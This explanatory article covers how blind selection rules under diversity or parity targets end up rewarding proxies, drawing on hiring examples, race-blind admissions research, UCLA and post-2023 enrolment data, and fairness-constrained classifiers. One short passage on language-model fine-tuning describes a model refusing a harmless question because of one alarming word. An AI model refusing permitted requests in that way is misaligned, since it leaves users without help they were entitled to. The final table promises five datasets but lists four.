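# How models come to reward or punish proxies when a variable is hidden but outcomes tied to it are constrained

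## Hidden variables, outcome targets and proxies

In statistics and machine learning, a proxy is an observable feature that carries information about something else. A postcode is a proxy for income, a first name for sex, and the wording of a question for the asker's purpose. Proxies cause trouble when an organisation bars a fact from its decisions but still requires results that depend on that fact. For example, a firm may remove sex from its job applications and also require equal hiring rates for women and men. The easiest way to meet both requirements is often to reward features that are more common among women. A well-qualified woman who lacks those features can then end up worse off than if the firm had imposed neither requirement.

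This is a theorem for simple selection rules but a hypothesis for language models. A chatbot cannot observe whether a user means harm, or whether a user who objects to an answer is right, yet its developers want results that depend on both.

A hidden variable is a fact that the model cannot observe when it decides. An outcome target is a requirement on results that depends on the hidden variable, such as equal hiring rates or no help for malicious users. A proxy is an observable feature that stands in for the hidden variable.

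### A hiring example

Suppose a firm has 50 jobs and 100 applicants, 50 men and 50 women. Each applicant has a score from 1 to 6 that captures everything relevant to the job. The application form also shows whether they have sung in a choir. Singing has no bearing on the job, but at every score, four in five women and one in five men have sung in a choir.

| Score | Men (singers) | Women (singers) |
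|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 (4) | 5 (4) |
| 5 | 5 (1) | 5 (4) |
| 4 | 10 (2) | 5 (4) |
| 3 | 5 (1) | 10 (8) |
| 2 | 5 (1) | 5 (4) |
| 1 | 5 (1) | 20 (16) |

The men score higher on average, and the reason doesn't affect the arithmetic. The firm wants the highest total score among the people it hires. Its best hiring rule depends on what else it must achieve and what information it may use.

| Situation | Who gets a job | Men | Women | Total score |
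|---|---|---|---|---|
| No target | everyone scoring 4 or more | 35 | 15 | 260 |
| Equal rates, sex visible | men scoring 5 or more, women scoring 3 or more | 25 | 25 | 250 |
| Equal rates, sex hidden | non-singers scoring 6, singers scoring 2 or more | 25 | 25 | 236 |

When sex is visible, the firm loses 10 points by hiring at equal rates, and the strongest candidates within each sex still come first. When sex is hidden, the firm loses 24 points, and the strongest no longer always come first. A woman who scores 5 and never sang loses her place, while a woman who scores 2 and did sing gets one. Accepting a less qualified member of a group while rejecting a better qualified one is called within-group reordering. Two of the women who lose out, the non-singers who score 5 and 4, would have been hired if the firm had set no target. Two men gain places because they sang.

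The firm's rule gives the highest total possible for a rule that uses only score and singing and fills the 50 jobs at equal rates. Drawing lots would equalise the rates on average without using a proxy, but the expected total would be 175.

### Treatment, impact and parity

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, distinguish treatment disparity (different rules for different groups) from impact disparity (different results for different groups). The single cutoff at 4 has impact disparity without treatment disparity, and the separate cutoffs for men and women have the reverse. The choir rule is appealing because it formally has neither.

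The choir rule is group-blind, meaning that it does not take group membership as an input. Somebody still had to know the applicants' sex to work out how much singing should count. Lipton and colleagues use the term disparate learning process for a training method that uses group membership during training but produces a group-blind rule. They also warn against reading the technical terms as legal ones. As they described it in 2017, US law on "disparate treatment" also covers intentional discrimination through proxies, such as literacy tests for voters, so a rule can satisfy the technical criterion and still fail the legal one.

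The firm's target is demographic parity, the requirement that favourable decisions be equally frequent in each group:

P(hired | woman) = P(hired | man)

In practice, people often relax it. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) describes versions that allow a small gap between the two rates, or that require one rate to be at least some fraction of the other. Some writers connect a fraction of 80 percent with a rule of thumb in US discrimination law.

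Parity fixes how many people from each group get jobs, but not which people. In their chapter *Classification*, Barocas and colleagues imagine a company that hires from two groups at the same rate but selects carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The company satisfies parity, but its careless hiring gives the second group an undeserved poor track record. The choir rule relies on the same freedom to choose who is selected within a group. The usual parity measures do not detect unfairness within groups. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) measures it by splitting total unfairness into a part between groups and a part within them. Of the methods compared there that build fairness into training, only one reduced the within-group part relative to an ordinary classifier.

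### Why hiding the variable changes the best rule

With no target, the firm does best with one cutoff for everybody. If a good hire is worth 1 to the firm and a bad hire loses it 0.5, the firm gains from hiring anyone whose chance p of working out satisfies p − 0.5(1 − p) > 0, or p > 1/3. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, use these values in a simulated population. They also prove that when the decision maker cares about fairness between groups as well as its own gain, the best rule has group-specific thresholds, however it weighs the two. Under some fairness measures, that rule can select people below a cutoff instead of those above it, but under demographic parity it always takes the members of each group with the highest p first.

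Their proof covers rules that are allowed to use group membership. A firm that can't use it can set separate cutoffs only as far as other features reveal each person's group. The blind rule does harm because singing identifies women imperfectly. If it identified them perfectly, the rule would reproduce the separate cutoffs, and hiding sex would change only how the rule looked.

Divol and Gaucher (2024) made this precise in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*. Suppose that a group-blind scoring rule produces the same distribution of scores in both groups, that the best unconstrained prediction does not, and that nobody's features determine their group. Then the rule cannot preserve the order of merit within the groups. The proof is by contradiction. If the rule did preserve the order, each score would correspond to one level of merit among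 women and one among men. Those two levels would have to be equal, because any given application could have come from either group. Merit would then have the same distribution in both groups, which contradicts the assumption about the best unconstrained prediction.

Divol and Gaucher also showed, for two groups and under mild assumptions, that the most accurate blind score satisfying parity depends on two quantities only: a person's expected merit, and how strongly the person's features point to one group over the other. For yes-or-no decisions they report a matching earlier result, in which the cutoff moves with the probability of group membership. The choir rule has exactly this form. One way to write it is

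hire if score > 6.1 − 5.3 × P(woman | score, singing)

Among non-singers who score 5, there are four men and one woman, so the probability of being a woman is 0.2, the cutoff is 5.04, and all five miss it. Among singers who score 2, there are four women and one man, so the cutoff falls to 1.86 and all five get jobs. Nobody set out to build a detector of women, but one became useful because the target had to be met with gender hidden.

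Guessing the hidden variable from the proxy is not enough to equalize hiring. If the firm treats every singer as a woman and every non-singer as a man, then applies the separate cutoffs of 3 and 5, it hires 28 men and 22 women. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) reports that this approach generally fails to reach parity. To close the remaining gap, the firm has to give the proxy more weight than its accuracy as a guess would suggest, which is why the choir rule's cutoffs are as far apart as 6 and 2.

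### Three causes of proxy use

Models also pick up proxies when nobody has imposed a target, and discussions of "proxy discrimination" often run the causes together.

Biased labels are one cause. A label is the answer the training data give for each example, such as "hired" or "rejected". If past managers turned down qualified women, a model trained to predict their decisions will learn to do the same. If the data omit sex, the model can still do this by marking down applicants for a proxy, such as singing in a choir. Lipton and colleagues simulated this kind of bias in real admissions data by changing a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections before training.

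A second cause is the omission of a useful variable. Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2018), in *On the Direction of Discrimination*, note that a model can acquire proxies merely by minimising its prediction error, if the missing attribute would improve prediction and can be approximately inferred from other features. These features can look innocuous. Barocas and colleagues give the example of visits to pinterest.com, which correlated slightly with being female in the United States. One such signal reveals little, but a browsing history with many of them can predict a person's sex fairly well. They also imagine a start-up that predicts income from DNA. Its model would do better than chance because DNA reveals ancestry, which correlates with income in some countries, even though no one designed it to use ancestry.

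Another cause is an outcome target imposed on a blind rule. This is the cause in the hiring example, and it matters for the cases that follow. The example assumes that the firm's scores are sound, and that once the score is known, neither sex nor singing helps predict merit. Singing therefore has no weight until the firm demands equal rates.

The causes can have opposite effects, since biased labels would make singing count against an applicant, while the target makes it count in her favour. They also occur together, as in the admissions experiment, where Lipton and colleagues imposed a parity constraint on top of the biased labels. Wang and colleagues trained a model, with no parity target, to predict whether released prisoners in Florida would be arrested again within two years. The model was not given their race, but its average score was 0.543 for African Americans and 0.438 for white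 people. The number of prior offences seemed to account for much of the gap, but we can't tell from the averages alone whether that number was a proxy for race, a real predictor of re-arrest, or a record of where the police had looked.

The cause of the original disparity also matters. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, object that parity measures treat gaps that arose in very different ways as the same problem. A firm that knew why its female applicants scored lower might find a remedy that doesn't rely on a proxy.

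### Shortcut learning as the rival explanation

When a neural network relies on an irrelevant cue, most researchers would first suspect shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. For example, an image classifier that had learned to detect grass recognised cows on grass but not on a beach. A pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but poorly on X-rays from elsewhere, because it had learned to identify the hospital, in part from a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

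In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the locations and scored well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the arrangement changed. Tests on data that resemble the training data cannot show whether a model has learned the intended rule or a shortcut.

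Newer models still rely on proxies. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models that handle both images and text against 124 misleading patterns, and even the strongest often relied on them. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found language models using the syntax of a sentence as a proxy for its subject area.

A model learns a shortcut when a cue happens to predict the label in its training data. This requires no outcome target, and suitable data can expose the shortcut as a mistake. The choir rule, by contrast, remains the best available rule even for a firm that knows everything about the applicant population, and it would pass any test on fresh applicants from that population. In a language model, though, a shortcut and an outcome target can produce the same behaviour. If a model refuses a harmless question because of one alarming word, the word may have appeared mostly in training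 examples that ended in refusal, or pressure to stop malicious users may have made the word worth penalising. To tell these explanations apart, one can hold the examples fixed and vary the pressure. If the word's influence grows with the pressure, that suggests the outcome target is responsible.

### How developers fine-tune language models

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using a very large collection of documents. They then shape how it behaves towards users, mostly by two methods.

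In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with replies they consider good and train the model to make those replies more probable. For example, training on dangerous requests paired with refusals teaches the model to refuse.

In preference training, people or other models compare several replies to the same prompt and pick the best one. Developers then adjust the model to make replies like those more likely, often after training a separate model to predict which replies will be picked.

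Neither method gives the model access to the user's intent or, after deployment, to the facts about who is right in a dispute. The developers' aim concerns those hidden facts, but the model has only text to go on. In this respect it resembles the hiring firm. The resemblance doesn't prove that the model will act as the firm does, because developers rarely write their aim down as an exact constraint, and training may not find the most efficient way to satisfy it.

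### Five questions for each case

The same five questions apply to a hiring rule and to a chatbot. For the invented firm the answers are short.

1. What is hidden? The applicant's sex.
2. What does the outcome target demand? Equal hiring rates for women and men.
3. Which proxy does the model use? Choir singing. In an experiment by Lipton and colleagues it was hair length.
4. Who is hurt? Well-qualified applicants who lack the proxy, including women whom the target was meant to help.
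5. What evidence shows that the target caused it? The applicants and their scores stay the same, and singing gains weight only when the firm imposes equal rates. For a trained model the equivalent is a second version trained on the same data without the target.

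## Race-blind university admissions with a diversity target

The hiring example needed a second feature, choir singing, as a proxy for sex. A university can have the same problem when the application form contains only a test score. If the university is not allowed to see an applicant's race but wants a minimum share of its places to go to an under-represented group, the score itself becomes the proxy, because some scores are more common in that group than in other groups.

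Economists studied this case in the 2000s, after several US states banned racial preferences in admissions and universities there looked for other ways to keep their classes diverse. The US Supreme Court extended the ban to the whole country in 2023.

### One score and two groups

Ray and Sethi (2009), in *A Remark on Color-Blind Affirmative Action*, imagine a college that judges applicants on a single score and wants the mean score of its intake to be as high as possible. Its applicants are black or white, and the white applicants score higher as a group. The college has a fixed number of places and wants black students to fill a given share of them, larger than the share they would get if it took the top scorers.

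Since the college can't see race, all it can choose is the chance of admission at each score. The standard method for such problems puts a price on each constraint. Call the score θ, and let b(θ) be the fraction of applicants with that score who are black. Admitting one more person with score θ is then worth

θ + λ + μ × b(θ)

The constant λ is negative and accounts for the place each admitted applicant takes up. The constant μ is positive and is the number of score points the college would give up to have one more black student. The college doesn't know whether an applicant is black, so it multiplies μ by the probability that they are.

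The college should admit everyone at a score where the sum is positive and no one at a score where it is negative. A lottery would make sense only where the sum is exactly zero. Ray and Sethi show that the sum can't be zero over a whole range of scores unless b(θ) is a straight line there, which they rule out as a degenerate case.

So the best rule involves no lottery. It also can't be monotone, where a monotone rule is one under which a higher score never lowers an applicant's chances. Without a lottery, a monotone rule must be a single cutoff, set by the number of places. The college would have used the same cutoff with no target, and we already know that it admits too few black students. The best rule must therefore admit people at some score while rejecting people at a higher one. Because it treats black and white applicants with the same score alike, this reordering happens within both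 groups.

Each extra point on the test adds one point to the first term of the formula, but b(θ) usually falls as the score rises. The reversal occurs where μ × b(θ) falls by more than one point for each point gained, so a higher score makes an applicant less attractive to the college.

### The example in numbers

In Ray and Sethi's example, 40 percent of applicants are black, and the college can admit a quarter of applicants and wants 20 percent of its places to go to black students. Scores follow a bell curve in each group, with the same spread but a mean of 0 for black applicants and 1.6 for white applicants. The best blind rule admits everyone scoring between 0.07 and 0.30 or above 1.94, and rejects everyone scoring below 0.07 or between 0.30 and 1.94.

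These cutoffs imply that λ is about −1.98 and μ is about 2.19, so the college admits an applicant if the score plus 2.19 times the black share exceeds 1.98.

| Score | Black share of applicants with that score | Score + 2.19 × share | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 90% | 1.96 | reject |
| 0.2 | 82% | 2.00 | admit |
| 1.0 | 26% | 1.57 | reject |
| 2.0 | 1% | 2.03 | admit |

Ray and Sethi compare this rule with three others, including a "sighted" rule and a monotone rule. The sighted rule uses race to set a separate score threshold for each group. The monotone rule is the best blind rule under which a higher score never lowers an applicant's chance of admission.

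| Policy | Who gets in | Black share of places | Mean score | Black mean | White mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No target | above 1.76 | 1% | 2.26 | 1.99 | 2.27 |
| Sighted | black applicants above 0.81, white applicants above 1.90 | 20% | 2.13 | 1.16 | 2.37 |
| Blind, best | 0.07 to 0.30, and above 1.94 | 20% | 1.87 | 0.23 | 2.28 |
| Blind, monotone | above 2.13, plus a 14% lottery from −0.92 to 2.13 | 20% | 1.75 | 0.15 | 2.15 |

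Meeting the target lowers the mean score by 0.13 with the sighted rule and by 0.39 with the best blind one. Both rules admit the same number of black applicants, but based on the score distributions, the blind rule rejects about 98 percent of those the sighted rule would admit. A third of all black applicants score between 0.30 and 1.94, and the blind rule rejects every one of them in favor of someone with a lower score.

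The blind rule also widens the gap between the mean scores of black and white students on campus, from 1.21 to 2.05. Ray and Sethi point out that this undermines a common argument for affirmative action, that diverse classes break down stereotypes.

### Rules that never punish a higher score

No college could announce such a rule, because an applicant who expected to score 1.0 would do better to answer some questions wrong and score 0.2. Chan and Eyster (2003), in *Does Banning Affirmative Action Lower College Student Quality?*, recognised that the best blind rule might have this form but considered only monotone rules. The best of those is the two-step rule in the last row of the table, which admits everyone at the top and runs a lottery across a wide range below. It has the lowest mean of the four policies, and in the example it also does worse than the non-monotone rule within each group.

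The 1999 working paper *Does Banning Affirmative Action Harm College Student Quality* treats diversity as something the college values alongside student quality, not as a fixed target. Under that assumption, a ban on affirmative action always reduces diversity, because the college must give up more quality for the same gain in diversity. The ban may also lower the average quality of admitted students.

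Ray and Sethi suggest that a college can also avoid the incentive problem by recruiting from two separate pools, such as elite high schools and largely segregated schools with lower scores. Within each pool a higher score always helps, and the reversal appears only between applicants from different pools. This approach works as long as few students can move from one pool to the other.

Percentage plans work in much the same way. Texas guarantees a place at its public universities to students in the top tenth of their high school class, and Florida and California adopted versions with different percentages. According to The Journalist's Resource, such plans depend on racial segregation between high schools. A student just outside the top tenth of a strong school can miss the guarantee while a weaker student elsewhere gets it.

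California's ban on racial preferences, Proposition 209, reduced the enrolment of under-represented groups across the University of California by at least 12 percent, according to the UC Office of the President's *The impact of Proposition 209 and access-oriented UC admissions policies*. In *College Enrollment Patterns After SFFA v. Harvard*, Bloem, Edwards and colleagues (2026) review research on the plans in Texas and California and conclude that they recovered some but not all of the lost representation. They report the smallest gains in states with highly segregated schools, even though the plans should work best there.

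There is also evidence that a percentage plan need not admit weaker students. *After Affirmative Action, Meritocracy?* (VerBruggen, 2023), a Manhattan Institute issue brief, cites a study of the Texas plan in which the students it brought in had higher test scores than the students from traditional "feeder" schools whom they displaced. The study looked at the plan alone and left out the students whom racial preferences would previously have helped.

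### What blindness costs

Ray and Sethi's example exaggerates the problem, since the means of its two groups are more than two standard deviations apart. Fryer, Loury and Yuret estimated the size of the problem in *An Economic Analysis of Color-Blind Affirmative Action* (2006), using the records of real students, among whom the gap in test scores was a little over one standard deviation.

They took the students who entered seven selective American colleges in 1989 and imagined that each college had to choose half of them while keeping the same proportion of black students. They used test scores, school grades, parents' education, family ties to the college and details of the home zip code to predict each student's class rank after four years and probability of being black. The best race-blind rule ranks applicants by predicted class rank plus a multiple of the predicted probability of being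 black, which is Ray and Sethi's formula with many features instead of one.

On a scale where the predicted class rank of the best possible intake is 100, the sighted rule averaged 98.7 across the colleges and the blind rule 96.2. The target therefore lowered predicted class rank about three times as much under the blind rule. A college with no target that ignored scores on the SAT, a standard US admissions test, would average 96.9. The additional loss from blindness ranged from less than one point at one college to 6.6 points at another, where none of the black students would have been admitted without a target.

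The threefold figure comes from the 2006 manuscript and matches the article published in 2008. An earlier version, *Color-Blind Affirmative Action* (2003), put the losses at four to five times those of the sighted rule.

The blind rule gets its result by changing the weights in the admission formulas. The share of black residents in an applicant's zip code counted against the applicant at all seven colleges when there was no target, but in the applicant's favour at all seven under the best blind rule. Under that rule, a higher SAT maths score counted against an applicant at four of the colleges, other things being equal. At the college with the largest loss, 100 extra points in maths added 7.6 to an applicant's total with no target and subtracted 3.7 under the blind rule.

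These estimates are based only on admitted students, so the weakest applicants are missing. Fryer and colleagues acknowledge that this could seriously bias the results and that they have no good remedy. Their predictions also left more than 60 percent of the variation in class rank unexplained.

A long-run cost may come on top, if applicants respond to the rule. Suppose that hard-working applicants get in with probability A₁ and the others with probability A₀. A blind rule gives both groups the same two probabilities, so the groups' admission rates can differ only because different fractions of them work hard:

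white rate − black rate = (white fraction − black fraction) × (A₁ − A₀)

A target of equal rates makes the left side zero. If a larger fraction of white applicants work hard, for instance because studying is easier for them, then A₁ must equal A₀ and hard work brings no advantage. In the model, the fraction of applicants who work hard falls towards zero as the target approaches equal rates. This result assumes that no admissions rule could motivate the applicants who find effort hardest. Fryer and colleagues had no data to test the result. A sighted rule avoids the problem because it can reward effort separately within each group.

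### UCLA after 2006

The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) is a rare test case because its target tightened while the ban stayed the same. The ban, Proposition 209, had applied since the class that entered in 1998. In 2006, after protests over how few black students were enrolling, UCLA's chancellor asked the admissions committee for a new process, citing distress outside the university about the numbers. UCLA had previously used separate readers for academic record and life circumstances. Under the new "holistic" process, each reader scored the whole application.

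*The Academic Consequences of Affirmative Action Bans Combined with Diversity Targets* (Zitzewitz, 2025) compares admissions decisions before and after the change. The black share of admitted students rose from 2.3 to 3.7 percent. The change in preferences reallocated 3,736 places, of which 1,495 moved from one racial group to another. The other 60 percent moved within groups, mostly towards applicants whose scores, grades and background made them look more likely to be black.

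The admission rate fell from 73.8 to 53.2 percent among black applicants with high SAT scores and low socioeconomic status, and rose from 11.7 to 17.4 percent among those with lower scores and better-educated parents. This is the kind of within-group reordering that Ray and Sethi describe, although the high-scoring group had only 65 applicants before the change and 77 after. Admission rates also fell for white and Asian applicants with high scores and low socioeconomic status.

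The group that the target was meant to help suffered much less harm than in the theory. Zitzewitz estimates that the new preferences raised the admission chances of 93 percent of black applicants. They turned about 16 expected black admissions into rejections and 429 expected rejections into admissions.

UCLA's process wasn't fully blind either. Black applicants already had better chances than others with the same recorded characteristics, and that advantage grew after 2006. Readers may have responded to race directly, or to parts of the application that the data omit, such as the high school. Zitzewitz finds that UCLA gave up four to five times as much, by its own earlier standards, as it would have by moving places directly between groups.

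In a simulation that raises the black share of admissions from 1.8 to 3.7 percent, direct racial preferences lower the average SAT score from 2011 to 2003 (out of 2400), while a strictly race-blind rule lowers it to 1867. The blind rule cannot use zip codes, which Zitzewitz expects courts to treat as too close to race, so it relies more heavily on weaker proxies. Its loss in SAT scores is more than 16 times the loss under direct preferences, but this ratio depends heavily on the assumptions. It falls to 7.3 if the college places no value on admitting disadvantaged students, and to 6.1 if the simulation accounts for who would enrol.

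### After the 2023 ruling

In June 2023 the Supreme Court ruled in *Students for Fair Admissions (SFFA) v. Harvard* that public and private colleges may not consider race in admissions. Colleges may still consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives, if the applicants tie it to a quality of character or an ability they would bring to the college.

Bloem and colleagues linked the records of more than 12 million College Board test-takers to their college enrolment. At highly selective colleges, the share of first-year students from under-represented minorities fell by 4 to 5 percentage points in autumn 2024, a relative drop of about 18 percent. High-achieving minority students were up to 10 percentage points less likely than the year before to enter such colleges, and went to less selective ones instead. If colleges had kept their old targets and met them through proxies,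 the racial make-up of their classes would have barely changed.

The share of students from lower-income neighbourhoods at highly selective colleges rose by about one percentage point. Bloem and colleagues see signs that the Ivy League and similar colleges moved towards class-based preferences, but the effect on national enrolment was slight. Many colleges seem to have accepted less diversity rather than lower their academic standards as far as a race-blind rule would require to preserve it, as Chan and Eyster's theory predicts. The figures cover only the first class after the ruling. Problems with the federal financial aid form also disrupted that admissions season, though Bloem and colleagues find little evidence that they explain the results.

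Colleges can also drop a measure on which the groups differ. The University of California stopped considering test scores in 2021, and VerBruggen notes that a year later UCLA admitted black students much as it had before the 1996 ban. He cautions that the pandemic makes such comparisons hard to interpret. Zitzewitz's simulations suggest that dropping tests would further lower the academic quality of the class admitted under a race-blind rule, because it removes information about merit as well as race.

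### Are such criteria unlawful proxies?

For decades, the law pushed colleges towards proxies for race. Before 2023, a college could use race only if it showed that reasonable race-neutral alternatives would not produce enough diversity, and the US Department of Education encouraged such alternatives in a 2003 report. Even the lawyers who sued Harvard promoted a plan based on socioeconomic status. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected at the hearing that these alternatives were "all subterfuges" and asked how they differed from considering race as one factor.

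VerBruggen, who opposes racial preferences, thinks his own side has to answer a version of this question. Few people would tolerate a neutral-looking rule that a college had calibrated to keep black applicants out.

The issue reached the courts in a dispute over Thomas Jefferson High School, a selective public school in northern Virginia. Its leaders had complained about the demographic results of an admissions process that relied heavily on academic measures, and they switched to one that admitted fewer Asian students. A district court ruled against the school, but an appeals court sided with it in 2023. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2024.

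The federal government has since become stricter. In July 2025 the Justice Department warned federally funded institutions that neutral criteria can be unlawful if they serve as proxies for race. The Associated Press's *Justice Department says Duke Law School illegally considered race in admissions* (2026) reports that a year later the department accused the school of using personal essays and first-generation student status as stand-ins for race. Duke replied that it was committed to following the law. The Justice Department (2026) announced in October that UCLA's law school had discriminated against white and Asian applicants to three entering classes, and Law360's *DOJ Says Berkeley Law Is Racially Biased In Admissions* reports a similar finding against Berkeley's. All of these are the department's own conclusions rather than court rulings.

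Some of the evidence against Duke is consistent with either a proxy or a direct preference. The department found that the white and Asian applicants whom Duke rejected in 2024 and 2025 had a higher median test score than the black applicants it admitted. In Ray and Sethi's example, rejected white applicants also have a higher median score than admitted black applicants under both the sighted rule and the best blind rule.

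The department also found that black and Hispanic applicants were much more likely to get in than white and Asian applicants with the same academic credentials. Credentials alone can't explain that gap, so Duke must have been responding either to race or to something else in the application that is correlated with it. The essays are an obvious candidate.

The test courts use to detect violations could encourage colleges to use proxies for race. Zitzewitz considers a court that predicts admission decisions from race and a list of permitted features, and requires race to make no difference. A college passes only if the number of minority students it admits equals the number expected from the permitted features of everyone it admits. To admit more minority students, it must therefore raise the expected number too, by favouring applicants of every race whose test scores and backgrounds resemble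 those of minority applicants.

### The case for family income

Supporters of class-based preferences reply that family income matters for reasons besides its correlation with race. Someone who earned good grades while growing up poor may have more ability than the grades show, and a college may want to reward overcoming hardship regardless of the effect on diversity. VerBruggen accepts much of this argument. Such preferences help disadvantaged applicants of all races, whereas the beneficiaries of racial preferences are often well off.

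In practice the two motives are hard to separate. Richard Kahlenberg, who argued for class-based preferences as an expert witness against Harvard, has recommended measures such as wealth and neighbourhood poverty partly because they are more closely linked to race than income is, but they are also real forms of disadvantage. One plan he modelled would have replaced Harvard's preferences for race and for the children of alumni, donors and staff with a large preference for disadvantaged applicants. By VerBruggen's account, it would have lowered the typical SAT score by 64 points on a 2400-point scale. The black share of the class would still have fallen from 14 to 10 percent.

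One way to separate the motives is to check whether the weight on hardship changes when the racial target does. At UCLA that weight fell by about two-thirds after 2006, despite pressure on the university to become more diverse. Income may have been a poor proxy for being black, and black applicants were the group at the centre of the protests. Among applicants with maths scores of 580 to 600, 4.6 percent of those in the lowest income bracket were black, against 3.9 percent in the highest. The Hispanic share was 26.6 percent in the lowest bracket and 11.4 percent in the highest. Poor applicants with high scores, who had been among the main beneficiaries of the old process, lost the most under the new one.

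## Group-blind classifiers for hiring and admissions

A college or firm can use a disparate learning process to tune its selection formula to a diversity target. The process trains a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories such as "hire" and "reject", on the records of past applicants. During training, it adjusts the weights on all features except sex or race until the results meet the target, and it uses sex or race only to check whether they do.

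Some researchers build such processes by altering the training data, for instance by changing some of the disadvantaged group's rejections to acceptances. Others leave the data alone and add a constraint or a penalty for unequal results. In *Fairness Constraints* (2015), Zafar, Valera and colleagues proposed the constraint that Lipton and colleagues later tested.

### How the constraint works

Zafar and colleagues wanted a classifier that an employer could train on past decisions, even biased ones. It had to ignore group membership and still accept people from each group at similar rates. They measured similarity as the ratio of one group's acceptance rate to the other's. If a firm hires 15 percent of the women who apply and 30 percent of the men, the ratio is 50 percent, well below the 80 percent rule of thumb.

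Their simplest classifiers multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and accept everyone whose total is zero or more. Training searches for the weights that best reproduce the past decisions. The ratio is hard to build into that search because it changes only when somebody's total crosses zero. Most small adjustments to the weights don't change the ratio, so they give no information about which direction would improve it.

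Zafar and colleagues therefore replaced the ratio with a quantity that responds to every adjustment, the covariance between group membership and the total:

−c ≤ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄) × dᵢ ≤ c

Here N is the number of past applicants, dᵢ is the total for applicant i, zᵢ is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and z̄ is the share of women. The developer chooses c, and a smaller c makes the constraint stricter. With two groups, the covariance is the women's average total minus the men's, multiplied by the share of women and the share of men. Setting c to zero forces the two averages to be equal.

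The classifier can raise the women's average relative to the men's by giving more weight to any feature that is more common among women, even if the feature has nothing to do with the job. The constraint acts like μ in Ray and Sethi's admissions formula, because it makes some loss of accuracy worthwhile if the gap between the groups shrinks.

But equal averages don't guarantee equal rates. Suppose four women have totals of −1, −1, −1 and 3, and four men have totals of −3, 1, 1 and 1. Both averages are zero, yet the classifier accepts one woman and three men. Zafar and colleagues found that lower covariance went with more equal rates in their data, but they acknowledge that they did not derive this link. *Too relaxed to be fair* reports that a model can satisfy many simplified constraints of this kind and still be surprisingly unfair.

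### Hair length and work experience

Lipton and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, using code its inventors had released, so that they would know how the hiring decisions had been made. They generated 2,000 applicants, about half of them women, and a past employer who had hired on work experience alone. An applicant with about ten years of experience had an even chance of being hired. The men averaged 11 years and the women 5. The women also had longer hair, which had played no part in the employer's decisions.

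An ordinary classifier, trained on 70 percent of these records and tested on the rest, learned to base its decisions on experience. Its accuracy, meaning how often it agreed with the past employer, was 96 percent, and it hired women at 26 percent of the men's rate. With the constraint, the women's rate rose to 105 percent of the men's, and accuracy fell to 74 percent.

In the constrained classifier, long hair could make up for missing experience. The classifier rejected several women because their hair was short, although they had 12 or more years of experience and the past employer would have hired them. Several men with long hair got jobs that their experience would not have earned them. Both classifiers learned from the same records, so the weight on hair length must have come from the constraint.

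Most of the 22-point fall in accuracy comes from requiring equal hiring rates. The past employer hired far more men, so any rule that equalises hiring rates has to depart from that employer's decisions. Given the way Lipton and colleagues generated experience and hiring decisions, separate experience cutoffs for women and men would equalise the rates with an accuracy of about 0.80. Only about six points of the fall come from hiding sex and from the imprecision of the method.

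Repeating the experiment with the formulas printed in the paper would give the same sex both longer hair and more experience. This looks like a slip, since the text describes women as having longer hair and less experience.

### Applications to a master's programme

Lipton and colleagues concede that nobody would knowingly use hair length in a hiring model. They therefore ran a similar test on about 9,000 applications to a master's programme in computer science at a large US university, submitted over 11 years. The files included each applicant's country of origin, fields of interest and scores on the GRE, a standard test for graduate admissions, as well as whether faculty reviewers had judged the applicant good enough.

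The reviewers had approved women and men at nearly the same rate, so a fairness constraint had nothing to correct. Lipton and colleagues therefore first turned a quarter of the women's acceptances into rejections. They then trained two classifiers blind to sex, one with the constraint and one without, and tested both on the half of the files they had held back.

The other features predicted sex only weakly. Lipton and colleagues trained another model to predict sex from them, and its AUC was 0.59. The model would therefore rate a random woman as more likely to be female than a random man 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It did better than chance because the proportion of women varied with features such as country and field of interest.

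Even this weak signal changed who got in. The constraint turned 43 acceptances into rejections, five of them for women whose applications looked more like a man's. Many of those who gained a place were men whose applications looked more like a woman's. Almost all the applicants whose outcome changed had been close to the cutoff, and the outcome stayed the same for about 4,000 others. Five women is a small number, and the test doesn't show how common such cases would be elsewhere. It does show that a blind constraint can hurt members of the group it was meant to help when the features are ordinary and the applicants are real.

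The constraint also did little for women as a group. Without it, the classifier admitted women at 71.4 percent of the men's rate. With it, the highest ratio Lipton and colleagues achieved was 77.6 percent, although the ratio in the reviewers' actual decisions was close to 100 percent. Separate thresholds for women and men raised the ratio to 78.3 percent at the same accuracy, and to about 100 percent when accuracy fell by less than one more point.

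Separate thresholds suit this kind of bias particularly well. Turning a random quarter of the women's acceptances into rejections multiplies every woman's recorded chance of admission by 0.75. This leaves the ranking among women unchanged, so a lower cutoff for women can correct the bias. If the reviewers had been biased against some women more than others, that ranking would have been wrong too, and no choice of cutoffs could have corrected it.

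### Five public datasets

Lipton and colleagues repeated the comparison on five public datasets, this time without adding bias. The ratios below compare how often each classifier gave the two groups a positive prediction. The last column gives the ratio for separate thresholds at the same accuracy as the constrained classifier.

| Dataset | Prediction | Groups | Ratio without constraint | Ratio with constraint | Accuracy without constraint | Accuracy with constraint | Ratio with separate thresholds |
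|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | earns over $50,000 | sex | 31% | 29% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 53% |
| Marketing | customer subscribes | marital status | 82% | 102% | 0.89 | 0.89 | 100% |
| Credit | defaults on credit card | sex | 88% | 85% | 0.82 | 0.74 | 100% |
| Employee | leaves the firm | marital status | 65% | 69% | 0.87 | 0.86 | 100% |
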